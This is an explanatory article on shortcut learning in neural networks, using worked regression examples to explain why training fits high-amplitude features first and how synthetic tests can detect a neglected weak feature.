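# Shortcut learning and the neglect of weak but predictive features in neural networks

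## What are shortcut learning and the neglect of weak features?

Shortcut learning happens when a neural network bases its predictions on a feature of the input that correlates with the right answer in the training data but may not elsewhere. A standard example is Waterbirds, a dataset that Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) introduced in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*. They cut birds from photographs and pasted them onto new backgrounds, so that 95% of waterbirds appear against water and 95% of landbirds against land. Only 56 of the 4,795 training images show a waterbird on land. A standard image network classified every training image correctly. Its test accuracy was 97.3% when the four combinations of bird and background were weighted by their share of the training data, but only 60.0% on the worst combination.

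One can describe this result as overuse of the background or underuse of the bird. These are different failures, and either can occur without the other, though papers often merge them. Underuse is less familiar. Networks often make little use of features that are faint in the input or hard to compute, even when those features predict the target as well as or better than the ones they do use.

### Features and how networks use them

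A feature is a function that takes an input and returns a number. *Sometimes less is more* (Paren, 2026) adopts this definition from earlier work. The definition is deliberately broad, covering both the average blueness of a photograph and the output of a long routine that finds and measures a bird's beak. A feature's predictivity is how reliably it indicates the target on its own in the training data. For a label of +1 or −1, predictivity is the share of training examples in which the feature's sign matches the label, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The background in Waterbirds has a predictivity of 0.95.

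Availability is how easily a network can extract and use a feature, regardless of how predictive the feature is. Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) introduced the term in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* because predictivity alone did not explain which features networks learned to use. Availability depends partly on amplitude, the scale at which a feature appears in the input, which increases with the feature's size, range or number of repetitions. For example, a lake that fills most of a picture has a greater amplitude than a beak that fills a few dozen pixels.

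A core feature's relation to the target is meant to hold wherever people use the model. A shortcut feature predicts the target in the training data but may not elsewhere, and is easy for the model to learn. Researchers have not agreed on a formal definition. Li, Gai and Zhang (2026), in *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective*, list three: a feature that works on familiar data and fails when the data change, a feature whose link to the label is not causal, and a feature that tiny adversarial changes to the input can overturn. They add their own, which compares two features by the errors a model makes when the features conflict. Under their definition, if a core feature exists, any classifier with accuracy strictly between zero and one has some shortcut feature, so the term also covers ordinary error.

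*Shortcut Learning in Feature-Based Algorithm Selection* (2026) proposes a narrower test. During training, the spurious feature must carry information about the target that the core feature lacks, and during deployment it must carry none. This test is precise, but it excludes Waterbirds, where the bird determines the label and the background adds no information once the bird is recognised, either in training or afterwards. The looser definition above covers both kinds of case.

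A trained model's reliance on a feature is how much its output changes with that feature when the other features stay fixed or point the other way. With Waterbirds, one can measure reliance on the background by pasting the same bird onto the opposite background and checking whether the model's answer changes. A model neglects a feature when it makes less use of it than the Bayes-optimal predictor would, meaning the predictor with the lowest possible expected error on the same data distribution. Ignoring a useless feature is not neglect, because the optimal predictor does not need it either.

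### What training minimises and what a test set can detect

Training adjusts a network's weights, written together as θ, to make the average loss over the n training examples small:

$$L(\theta) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell\big(f_\theta(x_i),\, y_i\big)$$

Here $f_\theta(x_i)$ is the network's score for example i, $y_i$ is the correct answer, and ℓ is a penalty for the mismatch between them. Squared loss, $\frac{1}{2}(f_\theta(x)-y)^2$, penalises distance from the target in either direction. Cross-entropy, also called log-loss, is the usual choice for classification, and for labels of +1 and −1 it is $\log(1+\exp(-y f_\theta(x)))$. The product $y f_\theta(x)$ is called the margin. It is positive when the score is on the correct side of the decision boundary, and it grows as the score moves further into that side. The cross-entropy is about 0.69 at a margin of 0, 0.13 at 2, and 0.007 at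 5. A larger margin always lowers the loss at least a little, but the loss never reaches zero.

Gradient descent computes the slope of the average loss with respect to each weight and moves every weight a small step downhill, $\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta\nabla L(\theta)$, where η is the learning rate. Practitioners almost always use the stochastic version, which estimates the slope from one example or a small batch at a time. Both losses depend only on the scores, so two networks that give the same scores have the same loss, even if one relies on the bird and the other on the lake. Rare counterexamples also add little to the loss because it is an average. The 56 waterbirds on land are 1.2% of the training set, so a network that got only those wrong would still be right on 98.8% of it.

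An ordinary test set usually doesn't reveal that a model relies on a shortcut. Practitioners usually split their data at random into a training part and a test part, so both follow the same distribution, and any correlation that a shortcut exploits in one is also present in the other. Such a test set is called "i.i.d.", for independent and identically distributed. A rule that used only the background would score 95% on a Waterbirds test set composed like the training set, while getting every waterbird on land and every landbird on water wrong. Sagawa and colleagues could see the failure because they knew which background each bird stood on, reported accuracy for each combination of bird and background, and built a test set in which each kind of bird appears equally often on both backgrounds. *Predicting is not Understanding* (2022) presents sets of models that perform alike on familiar data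 but behave differently on changed data, and concludes that validation on familiar data is not a reliable way to choose a model for other conditions.

### The 2020 account

Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues gave shortcut learning its name in April 2020, in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*. They grouped together problems that researchers had been describing separately as dataset bias, covariate shift or the Clever Hans effect, and they classified the rules a network might learn by which data they work on.

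Their example is a small task, telling pictures of stars from pictures of moons. Most possible rules fail even on the training pictures. "Star if there is a white pixel" fails, for example, because moons have white pixels too. Some rules fit the training pictures but fail on new pictures from the same source, which is overfitting. Shortcuts work on both but fail on data that differ systematically from the training set. A rule that also works on those data is the intended solution.

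In the training pictures, stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left, and moons at the top left or bottom right. Moons were also smaller. A network could therefore classify the pictures by shape, location or the number of white pixels, and all three rules would do equally well on an i.i.d. test. A three-layer fully connected network learned location, and its accuracy fell to chance once location was no longer correlated with shape. A convolutional network, which applies the same filters everywhere in an image, could not have relied on location. Whether a test reveals a shortcut also depends on which features it changes. If object sizes were random but positions kept their old pattern, a network that counts white pixels would fail, but one that uses location would still pass.

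People decide which rule counts as intended, as Geirhos and colleagues acknowledge. The Gradient's *Shortcuts*, a plain-language version by three of the same researchers, goes further and argues that because location and shape are both valid under the training set-up, there is no reason to expect a network to favour either. This is right about the data but too neutral as a prediction of what a network will learn, and the same researchers also write that networks always learn the easiest solution available. Much of the later research examines what makes a solution easy.

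The scheme classifies learned rules by their test results, so it cannot show whether the training data justified the mistake.

### Reliance without neglect, and neglect without a misleading feature

Sometimes the training data justify relying on a shortcut. Colored MNIST, from *Invariant Risk Minimization* (2019), turns a collection of handwritten digits into a two-class task, 0–4 against 5–9, and colours every digit red or green. A random quarter of the labels are flipped, so a digit's shape predicts its label only 75% of the time. Colour matches the label in 80% of the images in one training environment and 90% in the other, but in only 10% of the test images.

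The digit indicates the label correctly 75% of the time, which is odds of 3 to 1. The colour is correct with odds of 4 to 1 or 9 to 1, depending on the environment, and its errors are independent of the digit's. When the two disagree, the best guess in training is therefore the one the colour indicates. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (2021) reduces the task to two bits, one for digit and one for colour, and finds that the standard predictor's decision is simply the colour bit. The full-sized network behaved similarly, with 87.4% accuracy in training and 17.1% in test, while a network that saw only greyscale images reached 73.0% in test. This heavy reliance on an unreliable feature can be explained without any neglect of the digit, because the digit can change the best predictor's confidence but never its decision.

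Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy*, constructed the opposite situation. Each input contains one number equal to the label, a shortcut that matches the label 90% of the time but is ten times as large, and 298 numbers of pure noise. The Bayes-optimal predictor uses only the perfect feature. A linear model trained on 1,000 examples with cross-entropy classified all of them correctly, but scored under 40% on test data in which the shortcut matched the label only 10% of the time. Its training loss had fallen to around one billionth, so 
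incomplete training does not explain the failure. The model had used the shortcut to classify most training examples and the noise to classify the rest. It thus relied on an unreliable feature and neglected a reliable one. Puli and colleagues count Waterbirds as a task of this type because the bird's body determines the label.

Networks can also neglect a weak feature when no feature is misleading. In *Benign Oscillation of Stochastic Gradient Descent with Large Learning Rates*, Lu, Wu and colleagues (2023) analyse data in which every example contains a small signal and some also contain a much larger one. Both signals point to the correct class whenever they are present. Lu and colleagues prove that a small convolutional network trained with a low learning rate learns the large signal and makes little progress on the small one. The network then fails on new examples that lack the large signal.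 Such examples also occur in the training distribution, so the best predictor for that distribution needs the small signal, and ignoring it is neglect in the strict sense. It would not be if both signals were perfect and always present, because a network could then ignore either one without losing accuracy.

In Colored MNIST, a more thorough search for the lowest training error will not help, because the predictor with the lowest error relies on colour. Identifying colour as unreliable requires information from outside the pooled data, such as the fact that its reliability differs between the two environments. In the task of Puli and colleagues, the training data already single out the right predictor, and the problem is how training chooses among the many models that fit. A drop in accuracy on changed data does not distinguish the two cases. Hermann and colleagues therefore measure bias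 as the trained classifier's reliance on a feature minus that of an optimal classifier.

### Four meanings of "weak"

The word "weak" is also confusing because papers use it for at least four properties. Lu and colleagues use it to mean low amplitude, where the weak signal is a vector of small length.

In statistics, "weak" often refers to a small contribution to the target. *Model Selection in High-Dimensional Linear Regression using Boosting with Multiple Testing* (2026) has a test design headed "weak signal", in which the outcome is 0.2 times one variable plus 1 times each of two others, plus noise. The variable with the small coefficient is largely a blend of the other two, so its covariance with the outcome is about 1.40, against 1.12 for each of them. It would therefore appear to be the strongest of the three if the variables were examined one at a time.

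A third usage concerns low predictivity. *Feature selection by Higher Criticism thresholding* (2008) describes data, typical of genomics, in which only a few of the measured features are useful, and each of those separates the classes only slightly. Confusingly, it calls the size of that separation "amplitude". The usage continues in *Multiclass Classification with Rare Useful Features* (2026), which extends the same model to more than two classes. Ordinary training does not necessarily neglect such features. *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (2018) found that a standard classifier puts weight even on pixels that correlate very weakly with the label.

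Finally, a feature may be called weak because a network has trouble extracting it. Paren's experiments use parity, where the label depends on whether the number of ones in a hidden half of a bit string is odd or even. Without noise, this feature has a predictivity of 1, but it gets harder to learn as the string gets longer. Paren calls this low availability and notes that researchers have no common definition of what makes a function "simple". Formal measures can also mix these senses of weakness. Hermann and colleagues object that the notion of feature strength in a 2021 theory by Pezeshki and colleagues combines predictivity with availability.

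From here on, a weak feature is one with low amplitude. Features that are weak in other senses are described as having a small coefficient, having low predictivity, or being hard to extract. The term is reserved for amplitude because low amplitude alone gives no statistical reason to use a feature less. Recording a distance in kilometres instead of metres makes the numbers a thousand times smaller, but the best predictor can multiply its coefficient by a thousand and keep the same error. If a trained network still uses the rescaled feature less, the cause lies in the training. This argument assumes that noise does not obscure the feature, since that would make it less predictive too. Lu and colleagues ensure this by constructing noise that has no component along either signal.

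## Why does training fit strong features first?

Training can underuse a low-amplitude feature even in linear regression, where one can work out its whole course by hand.

### Independent features

Suppose the target is $y = z_1 + z_2$, where $z_1$ and $z_2$ are independent features with mean 0 and variance 1. The model receives inputs $x_i = a_i z_i$, where $a_i$ is the amplitude, and predicts $\hat y = w_1x_1 + w_2x_2$. Its weights start at zero. If $a_1 = 1$ and $a_2 = 0.1$, the weights $w_1 = 1$ and $w_2 = 10$ give zero error, so the Bayes-optimal predictor uses both features in full.

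With very small steps, gradient descent follows a smooth path called gradient flow, on which time t is the number of steps multiplied by the learning rate. For squared loss the weights obey

$$\frac{dw_i}{dt} = \mathbb{E}\big[x_i(y-\hat y)\big] = a_i\,(1 - a_i w_i), \qquad\text{so}\qquad a_i w_i(t) = 1 - e^{-a_i^2 t}.$$

The product $a_iw_i$ is the share of feature i that has reached the prediction. It passes 95% at $t = \ln 20 / a_i^2$, which is 3.0 for the strong feature and 300 for the weak one. At a learning rate of 0.01, the strong feature takes 300 steps and the weak one takes 30,000. When the strong feature reaches 95%, the weak one is at 3%.

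A tenfold drop in amplitude slows learning a hundredfold because the smaller input produces a smaller gradient and its weight has to grow to 10 instead of 1. Raising the learning rate can only partly compensate, because the strong feature's weight diverges at rates above 2. At a rate of 1, gradient descent fits the strong feature in one step but needs 299 steps to bring the weak one to 95%.

### Early stopping and ridge penalties

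In this example the weak feature is only late, and enough training would recover it. But practitioners often stop early to avoid fitting noise, and they often add a penalty on large weights. In linear regression the penalised method is ridge regression, which minimises $\mathbb{E}(y-\hat y)^2 + \lambda\lVert w\rVert^2$. In neural networks the usual equivalent is weight decay. For the two independent features, ridge regression recovers the share

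$$\frac{a_i^2}{a_i^2+\lambda}.$$

With λ = 0.01, this is 0.99 for the strong feature and 0.50 for the weak one. Further training does not change these numbers, because they describe the minimum of the penalised loss. The weak feature needs a weight of 10 to contribute as much as the strong feature does with a weight of 1, and the penalty on that weight is a hundred times larger.

*A Continuous-Time View of Early Stopping for Least Squares* (Ali, Kolter and Tibshirani, 2018) compares gradient flow with ridge regression for any set of inputs. Both methods shrink the fit most along directions in which the inputs vary least, and they behave similarly when t = 1/λ. At that setting, the estimation error of gradient flow is never more than 1.69 times that of ridge. For λ = 0.01, the matching time is t = 100, at which gradient flow has recovered 63% of the weak feature and ridge recovers 50%. The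 paper also shows that the weights at any moment of gradient flow are the exact solution of a penalised regression. The penalty is heavier on low-variance directions and relaxes as training goes on.

This shrinkage can reduce the error caused by noise. If the target contains noise of variance σ² and there are n training examples, fully fitting one feature adds σ²/n to the expected error on the training inputs, whatever the feature's amplitude. This follows from the error formula that Ali and colleagues give. With σ² = 1 and n = 100, fitting either feature adds 0.01 to the error and leaving it out adds 1, so both are worth fitting. Ridge with a well-chosen λ is the best estimator if the noise is normal and the true coefficients come from one normal distribution with the same spread in every direction. Low-amplitude features would then usually contribute little to the target. In the example,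 however, the coefficients are 1 and 10 and the two features contribute equally, so the shrinkage neglects a useful feature.

### Two copies of the same information

Now let both inputs carry the same feature, with $y = z$ and $x_i = a_i z$. Any weights with $w_1 + 0.1\,w_2 = 1$ fit perfectly. For example, weights (1, 0) use only the strong input, (0, 10) use only the weak one, and (0.5, 5) draw half the prediction from each.

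Training chooses among these without any penalty in the loss. The gradient is always a multiple of the amplitude vector (1, 0.1), so weights that start at zero can only move along that direction. They stop at

$$w = \frac{a}{\lVert a\rVert^2} = \frac{(1,\;0.1)}{1.01} \approx (0.990,\;0.099).$$

This is the minimum-norm solution, meaning the perfect fit with the smallest sum of squared weights. Each input's contribution to the prediction is its weight times its amplitude, which gives 0.990 for the strong input and 0.0099, or about 1% of the output, for the weak one. If the strong input changes sign in new data while the weak one stays correct, the output becomes −0.98z, almost exactly the reverse of the right answer. If only the weak input changes sign, the output is still 0.98z.

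Longer training would change nothing here. The error has already reached zero and there is no gradient left to move the weights. (With cross-entropy a related effect, gradient starvation, can occur even though the loss never reaches zero.)

A model may make little use of a weak feature for two reasons. One is delay, where the feature's share is still rising and would reach its best value if training continued. The other is displacement, where a strong feature already makes the contribution the weak one could have made. Delay lowers accuracy on the training distribution, and early stopping or a penalty can make that reduction permanent. Displacement by an equally predictive feature does not lower accuracy on familiar data, so it is not neglect in the strict sense, but it leaves the model vulnerable if the strong feature later stops being predictive.

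### A noisy strong feature and an exact weak one

The two effects can also combine. Let the target again be $y = z$, let the strong input be z plus independent noise of variance 0.25, and let the weak input be exactly 0.1z. Zero error requires weights (0, 10), which use only the weak input. The best predictor that uses only the strong input has an error of 0.20.

The speed of training depends on the covariance matrix of the inputs,

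$$\Sigma = \begin{pmatrix} 1.25 & 0.1\\ 0.1 & 0.01\end{pmatrix},$$

whose eigenvalues are about 1.258 and 0.00199. Along each eigenvector, the distance between the weights and their best values shrinks at a rate equal to the eigenvalue. In the table, a contribution is the amount of z that each input adds to the prediction, so the best values are 0 for the strong input and 1 for the weak one.

| Time | Mean squared error | Contribution of strong input | Contribution of weak input |
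|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 3 | 0.20 | 0.77 | 0.01 |
| 100 | 0.13 | 0.65 | 0.19 |
| 300 | 0.06 | 0.44 | 0.45 |
| 1,000 | 0.004 | 0.11 | 0.86 |
| 1,500 | 0.0005 | 0.04 | 0.95 |

The error falls from 1 to 0.20 in three time units and then takes about 174 units to halve. The weak input takes 1,500 units to reach 95%, five times as long as it took beside an independent strong feature. The strong input accounts for 80% of the variance of z, so only a fifth of the weak input's variance, 0.002 out of 0.01, distinguishes it from the strong input. The network at first uses the strong feature in place of the weak one, and further training slowly corrects this.

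A ridge penalty of 0.01 prevents that. The contributions settle at 0.66 and 0.17 and the error at 0.14, close to their values at time 100 without the penalty. This is neglect in the strict sense, because a perfect predictor exists and the data are sufficient to identify it.

### Deep linear networks

A neural network multiplies weights together across its layers. This changes how it learns even when every layer is linear and the network as a whole can only compute what a single layer could. Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2013), in *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning*, worked out the time course for inputs that have been whitened, which means rescaled and recombined so that they are uncorrelated and have equal variance. They split the correlation between inputs and outputs into components. Each component links one pattern in the input to one pattern in the output, with a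 strength s. In a network with one hidden layer, small and suitably aligned starting weights make the components evolve independently, and the learned strength u of each one follows

$$\tau\frac{du}{dt} = 2u\,(s-u),$$

where τ sets the unit of time. The extra factor of u arises because u is the product of two weights, and the slope for each weight is proportional to the other. While both are near zero, neither can move much. They grow exponentially, slowly at first in absolute terms, and then rise quickly to s.

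Suppose u starts at one millionth and τ is 1. A component of strength 1 goes from 5% to 95% learned between times 5.4 and 8.4, and a component of strength 0.1 does so between times 43 and 72. From time 8.4 to 43 the loss is almost flat, and an observer might reasonably conclude that training had finished. Such plateaus occur near saddle points, where the slope is close to zero even though moving in some direction would lower the loss.

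Whitening removes differences in amplitude, so a low s here means that a component has a small coefficient in the target. The same equation also applies to differences in amplitude if each input $x_i = a_iz_i$ has its own chain of two weights. The recovered share r then obeys $dr/dt = 2a_i\,r(1-r)$. From the same starting weights, r reaches 95% at time 8.4 for the strong feature and at about time 95 for the weak one. The weak feature takes about 11 times as long, instead of 100 times, so the second layer narrows the gap in this case, but it also makes the network learn each feature more suddenly.

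Depth matters most when the inputs are already whitened. Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2018), in *A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks*, compared the two-layer network with a single layer, in which every component follows $s(1-e^{-t/\tau})$. The single layer learns all components over the same period, whatever their strength, while the two-layer network learns the strong ones first. One of their small datasets lists properties of a canary, a salmon, an oak and a rose. The two-layer network separates animals from plants before it separates birds from fish, because the broader distinction explains more of the data. Its prediction that the salmon can fly rises for a while, then falls once it has learned the finer distinction. A single-layer network provably never makes this kind of temporary error.

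For L layers, Jacobs and Burkholz (2026), in *From Parallel to Sequential*, restate the result as

$$\frac{du}{dt} = L\,u^{\,2-2/L}\,(s-u),$$

up to a change in the unit of time. With one layer the power of u is zero and the wait disappears. With more layers the power rises towards 2, which slows the start further.

How far this holds for nonlinear networks is partly an empirical question. In 2013, Saxe and colleagues found that a network with tanh units learned a hierarchical task on nearly the same schedule as the linear formula predicts, though they warned that the agreement probably depended on the task. Zhang, Saxe and Latham extended the theory to fully connected, convolutional and attention-based networks in *Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics Explains A Simplicity Bias Across Neural Network Architectures* (2025). They define a function as simple if a network can express it with few hidden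 neurons, convolutional kernels or attention heads, and argue that training moves from functions that need few of these units to functions that need more.

The order in which a network learns features also depends on the optimiser. Muon, a recent optimiser used to train large language models, rescales each update so that all its components have about the same size. Dragutinović, Zhang and Ranganath (2026), in *To Use or not to Use Muon*, analysed a simplified version on deep linear networks. Gradient descent learns a component of strength s in time proportional to 1/s. Under the simplified Muon, all components grow at the same speed, so each takes time proportional to √s and the weakest finish first.

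They then trained a convolutional network on handwritten digits with one added pixel, whose position revealed the class. Ordinary stochastic gradient descent relied mainly on the digit, while Muon came to rely more on the pixel. When the pixel was faint, gradient descent reached higher peak accuracy than Muon on images without it, but when the pixel was bright, Muon did better. Fitting strong features first therefore helps when the core feature is stronger than the shortcut and hurts when it is weaker.

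Small training batches may make networks learn strong components first again. Jacobs and Burkholz show that when the noise in the gradient estimate is large compared with the gradient, Muon's average update becomes roughly proportional to the gradient, which restores this order. Their proof covers linear networks with simplified noise. In vision and language models, they found that smaller batches gave internal representations with lower effective rank, as the theory predicts. This is indirect evidence about the order of learning.

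### Wide networks and the neural tangent kernel

There is a second way to extend the regression result, which allows nonlinear networks but requires them to be very wide. A gradient step that raises the score for one input also changes the score for others. The neural tangent kernel measures how much:

$$K(x,x') = \nabla_\theta f_\theta(x)\cdot\nabla_\theta f_\theta(x').$$

Two inputs are similar in this sense if the same changes to the weights affect both scores. In an ordinary network the kernel changes during training, but in the limit of infinite width it stays fixed. Under squared loss, the network's errors on the training examples then separate into independent components, one along each eigenvector of the kernel matrix. The component along eigenvector i shrinks as $e^{-\eta\lambda_i t}$, where $\lambda_i$ is its eigenvalue, so the network learns a feature early if it lines up with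 an eigenvector that has a large eigenvalue.

The two independent features from the regression example are a special case. For a linear model, the gradient of the output with respect to the weights is the input, so $K(x,x') = x\cdot x'$. The eigenvalues divided by the number of examples are $a_1^2$ and $a_2^2$, and the rates match those derived above.

Lim, Kim and Moon (2026), in *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK*, applied this to shortcuts by modelling the training data as clusters of examples with shared attributes and calculating the eigenvalues for a linear network. If the cluster centres are at right angles, each centre increases the eigenvalue of its direction by its squared length times the fraction of examples in the cluster. The network can therefore learn a feature faster if it is large in each input or appears in many of them. With centres of equal length, a cluster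 holding 95% of the examples adds 19 times as much as one holding 5%.

They also examined the least-squares solution that training converges to. In this solution, a direction with centre length m and fraction π contributes $\pi m^2/(\pi m^2 + v)$ to the score at its own centre, where v is the average variance within clusters. This is the ridge formula with v in place of the penalty. With v = 0.1 and centres of length 1, the direction of a cluster holding 45% of the data contributes 0.82, and that of a cluster holding 5% contributes 0.33. This solution is the best linear predictor for that distribution under squared loss, so the common feature's greater influence is not evidence that training neglected the rarer one.

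Experiments by Lim and colleagues suggest that the connection between eigenvalues and shortcuts holds in real networks. As they enlarged a patch in one corner of handwritten digits from 1×1 to 7×7 pixels, the shortcut label became more closely aligned with the kernel's top eigenvectors. In a pretrained ResNet-18, a standard image network, shortcut labels for Waterbirds and for a dataset of celebrity faces were also more closely aligned with the top eigenvectors than the true labels were. These image tests are not fully independent, because the researchers chose the shortcut labels by inspecting the network's predictions on test images.

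### Why standardising the inputs is only a partial cure

An obvious remedy in the regressions is to divide each input by its standard deviation. The two independent features then take 3 time units each to learn. Where a noisy strong input competed with an exact weak one, the weak input reaches 95% in about 22 time units instead of 1,500. If the inputs are copies of the same feature, each supplies half the prediction, so the output falls to zero when one of them changes sign. This is better than a confidently reversed prediction, but it is still wrong.

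Standardising works in this example because each feature has its own input. In an image, a feature is usually spread over many pixels. Suppose 900 background pixels all equal $z_1$, nine pixels on a bird's beak all equal $z_2$, and the target is again $z_1 + z_2$. Every pixel already has variance 1, so standardising changes nothing. But each pixel adds its own weight and gradient, so the background's contribution to the prediction grows as $1-e^{-900t}$ and the beak's as $1-e^{-9t}$. The background is learned 100 times faster, the same ratio as for amplitudes of 1 and 0.1. If both sets of pixels carried the same feature, the beak would supply about 1% of the output.

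Whitening the whole image would equalise these two groups, since it rescales combinations of pixels. It would also magnify combinations that are almost entirely noise. Even when the inputs are white, a network with more than one layer still learns components with large coefficients first, as Saxe and colleagues show.

Many useful features are not weighted sums of pixels at all. A beak can appear anywhere in a picture and at any angle, so detecting it requires a nonlinear function. Karkada, Turnbull and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting kernel regression learning curves from only raw data statistics*, give an approximation for how quickly a kernel method learns such functions. They describe each one as a polynomial in the main directions of variation in the data. If $\gamma_i$ is the variance along direction i, and the polynomial has degree $\alpha_i$ in that direction, its eigenvalue is about

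$$\lambda_\alpha \approx c_{|\alpha|}\prod_i \gamma_i^{\alpha_i},$$

where $c_{|\alpha|}$ depends on the kernel and on the total degree. In the regression examples $\gamma_i$ was the squared amplitude. A feature that depends on the product of three directions, each with variance 0.01, has the factor 0.01³, or one millionth, so low amplitudes compound. Whitening would make the variances equal but would leave the differences between degrees. Networks also tend to learn slowly varying functions before rapidly varying ones, as Rahaman, Baratin and colleagues found in *On the Spectral Bias of Neural Networks* (2019).

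The approximation is exact only in limiting cases with Gaussian data, but Karkada and colleagues found that it held well on several sets of real images. Fully connected networks that could change their internal features also learned the polynomials in the predicted order. The kernels treat all rotations of the input alike, which suits fully connected networks but does not account for the local structure that convolutional networks use.

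Text poses the same difficulty. A language model receives a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and no single token indicates whether one sentence contradicts another. Rescaling that feature would first require a function that computes it, which is what training is supposed to find.

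## How do synthetic regression tests detect a neglected feature?

In a linear regression, researchers can calculate how much a weak feature affects the prediction and how much it should. In a nonlinear network, they have to measure the feature's effect, and they can tell whether the network neglects the feature only if they also know how the best predictor would use it. They seldom know this for real photographs, so they generate data from equations they choose.

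### Building a test

A simple test starts with two hidden variables, $z_1$ and $z_2$, each with mean 0 and variance 1. The experimenter then constructs a target y and an input vector x:

$$y = \beta_1 z_1 + \beta_2 z_2 + \varepsilon, \qquad x = M\begin{pmatrix} a_1 z_1\\ a_2 z_2\end{pmatrix} + \nu.$$

The ratio $a_1/a_2$ determines how faint the weak feature is, and β sets each feature's coefficient in the target. The correlation between $z_1$ and $z_2$ determines how well one can substitute for the other. The matrix M mixes the features so that no input carries only one of them. The noise ε limits how well any model can predict the target, while ν adds noise to the inputs. To test amplitude alone, one lowers $a_2$, leaves the target unchanged, and reduces the noise on the weak feature in proportion so that the feature stays equally predictive.

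If all the variables are Gaussian, the best predictor under squared loss is linear, with weights $\mathrm{Cov}(x)^{-1}\mathrm{Cov}(x,y)$. Researchers can calculate these weights before training from the parameters they chose for the synthetic data. In other cases, the best predictor is the average of y given x, which may need numerical approximation.

Published designs are often more complicated. *How are linear representations learned?* (2026) builds a task from two factors, with strengths of 3.0 for shape, 2.0 for colour and 2.0 for their interaction. It mixes them with a random matrix, adds noise, applies a tanh function and adds noise again. A network must then partly undo a nonlinear transformation, but the best predictor no longer has a simple formula. *CFNN* (2026) uses 5,000 examples with four features that determine the target, four of pure noise, two that nearly duplicate information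 in the true features, and a deceptive one whose correlation with the target is 0.8 in training. This mainly tests whether a model ignores irrelevant inputs, rather than whether it uses every relevant one.

### What to measure

The most direct measure is the recovered coefficient, which is how much the output changes when the experimenter changes one hidden variable and holds the others fixed. Dividing it by the feature's true coefficient gives the recovered share. *Predicting with High Correlation Features* (2019) uses a related measure for deep networks, the average absolute slope of the output with respect to each input, $\mathbb{E}\,|\partial f/\partial x_i|$. In linear regression, this is the coefficient's absolute value.

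Slopes can misrepresent how much a network uses a feature. They measure the change in output per unit of input, so a fainter feature needs a steeper slope to contribute equally. Averaging their absolute values counts fluctuations in the output that don't help prediction as use of the feature. Averaging signed slopes avoids this, but they can cancel to zero when the direction of a feature's effect depends on another feature, as in $y = z_1z_2$.

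Another approach is to shuffle a feature's values among the test examples, or replace them all with their average, and measure how much the error grows. Suppose $y = z_1 + z_2$, the two features are independent with unit variance, and the model recovers a share $s$ of one of them. Shuffling that feature raises the mean squared error by $2s$, while replacing it with its average raises the error by $2s - s^2$. A model that recovers half the feature therefore shows 50% of the increase that full use would produce under shuffling, but 75% under replacement. At a share of 0.1 the figures are 10% and 19%, so replacement makes partial use look more complete than it is.

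Shuffling results are harder to interpret when features are correlated. If two features have a correlation of 0.85, the typical gap between them is 0.55 standard deviations, and shuffling one of them widens it to 1.41. The network then receives inputs unlike any it has seen, and its error may reflect that as much as its use of the feature. *AICO* (2025), a significance test that replaces one feature at a time with its training average, was tried on a synthetic regression that includes a pair with this correlation. It flagged every feature in the true equation and no others. But such a test detects only whether a model uses a feature, not whether it uses it enough. With enough test data, a feature used at a tenth of its proper strength would also be significant.

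Summary scores can also hide a neglected feature. *CFNN* divides the total importance assigned to irrelevant features by the total assigned to the four true features. A model could ignore one of the four and still score well by relying on the other three.

One can also make features conflict. Bombari and Mondelli (2025), in *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression*, replace the core feature c with an independent draw $\tilde c$, leave the spurious feature s in place, and measure how far the output still follows the original target:

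$$\mathcal{C} = \mathrm{Cov}\big(f(\tilde c, s),\, y\big).$$

This covariance is zero if the model ignores s, but it is also zero if the model gives the same output for every input. Bombari and Mondelli show that a very large ridge penalty drives the covariance towards zero while making ordinary predictions worse. Low reliance on a shortcut is therefore not evidence that a model uses the core feature well.

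### Input noise

A network can recover too little of a feature for reasons other than preferring another one. Of these, measurement noise is the easiest to mistake for neglect. Ting (2026), in *Why Machine Learning Models Systematically Underestimate Extreme Values II*, studied this noise using the relation y = 2x. Ting trained a network with two hidden layers of 64 units each on 1,000 values of x with Gaussian noise added, then measured the slope of the predictions against the true targets. The slope would be 1 if the predictions covered the full range.

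Statisticians have long known that noise in x flattens a fitted line. The slope shrinks by the attenuation factor

$$\lambda = \frac{1}{1+\mathrm{SNR}^{-2}},$$

where SNR, the signal-to-noise ratio, is the standard deviation of the true x divided by that of the noise. For ratios of 0.3, 1 and 3 the formula gives 0.08, 0.50 and 0.90. The network's slopes were about 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9, so thousands of extra parameters made no difference. More data would not remove the effect, and no strength of weight decay that Ting tried changed the slope.

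Ting calls this shrinkage a bias because astronomers often want the relation between the true x and y. The proposed correction, LatentNN, estimates the true inputs together with the network's weights, and requires the size of the measurement errors to be known. However, the shrinkage is correct for predicting y from an equally noisy reading. An extreme reading is probably partly due to noise, so the best guess lies closer to the average. Under squared loss, the slope of a Bayes-optimal predictor's output against the target equals the fraction of the target's variance that it explains, which is below 1 whenever the inputs do not fully determine the target.

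For a feature of amplitude a and noise variance σ², the attenuation factor is $a^2/(a^2+\sigma^2)$. This has the same form as the ridge formula for independent features, so noise and a ridge penalty can produce identical coefficients. The table gives figures for a weak feature of amplitude 0.1 and a strong one of amplitude 1. The noise on each input has a standard deviation of 0.1, and the ridge penalty is 0.01.

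| Situation | Share recovered | Best share | Rise in error after shuffling | Neglect? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean inputs, penalty | 0.50 | 1.00 | 1.00 | Yes |
| Noisy inputs, no penalty | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 | No |
| Noisy inputs, penalty | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.67 | Yes |
| Exact copy of the strong feature, no penalty | 0.01 | Any | 0.0002 | No |

Neither the recovered share nor the shuffling test can distinguish the effect of the penalty from the effect of the noise. The weak copy is only redundant, although it looks the most neglected of all. Interpreting any of these results requires knowing the best share.

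### Training time, normalisation and network size

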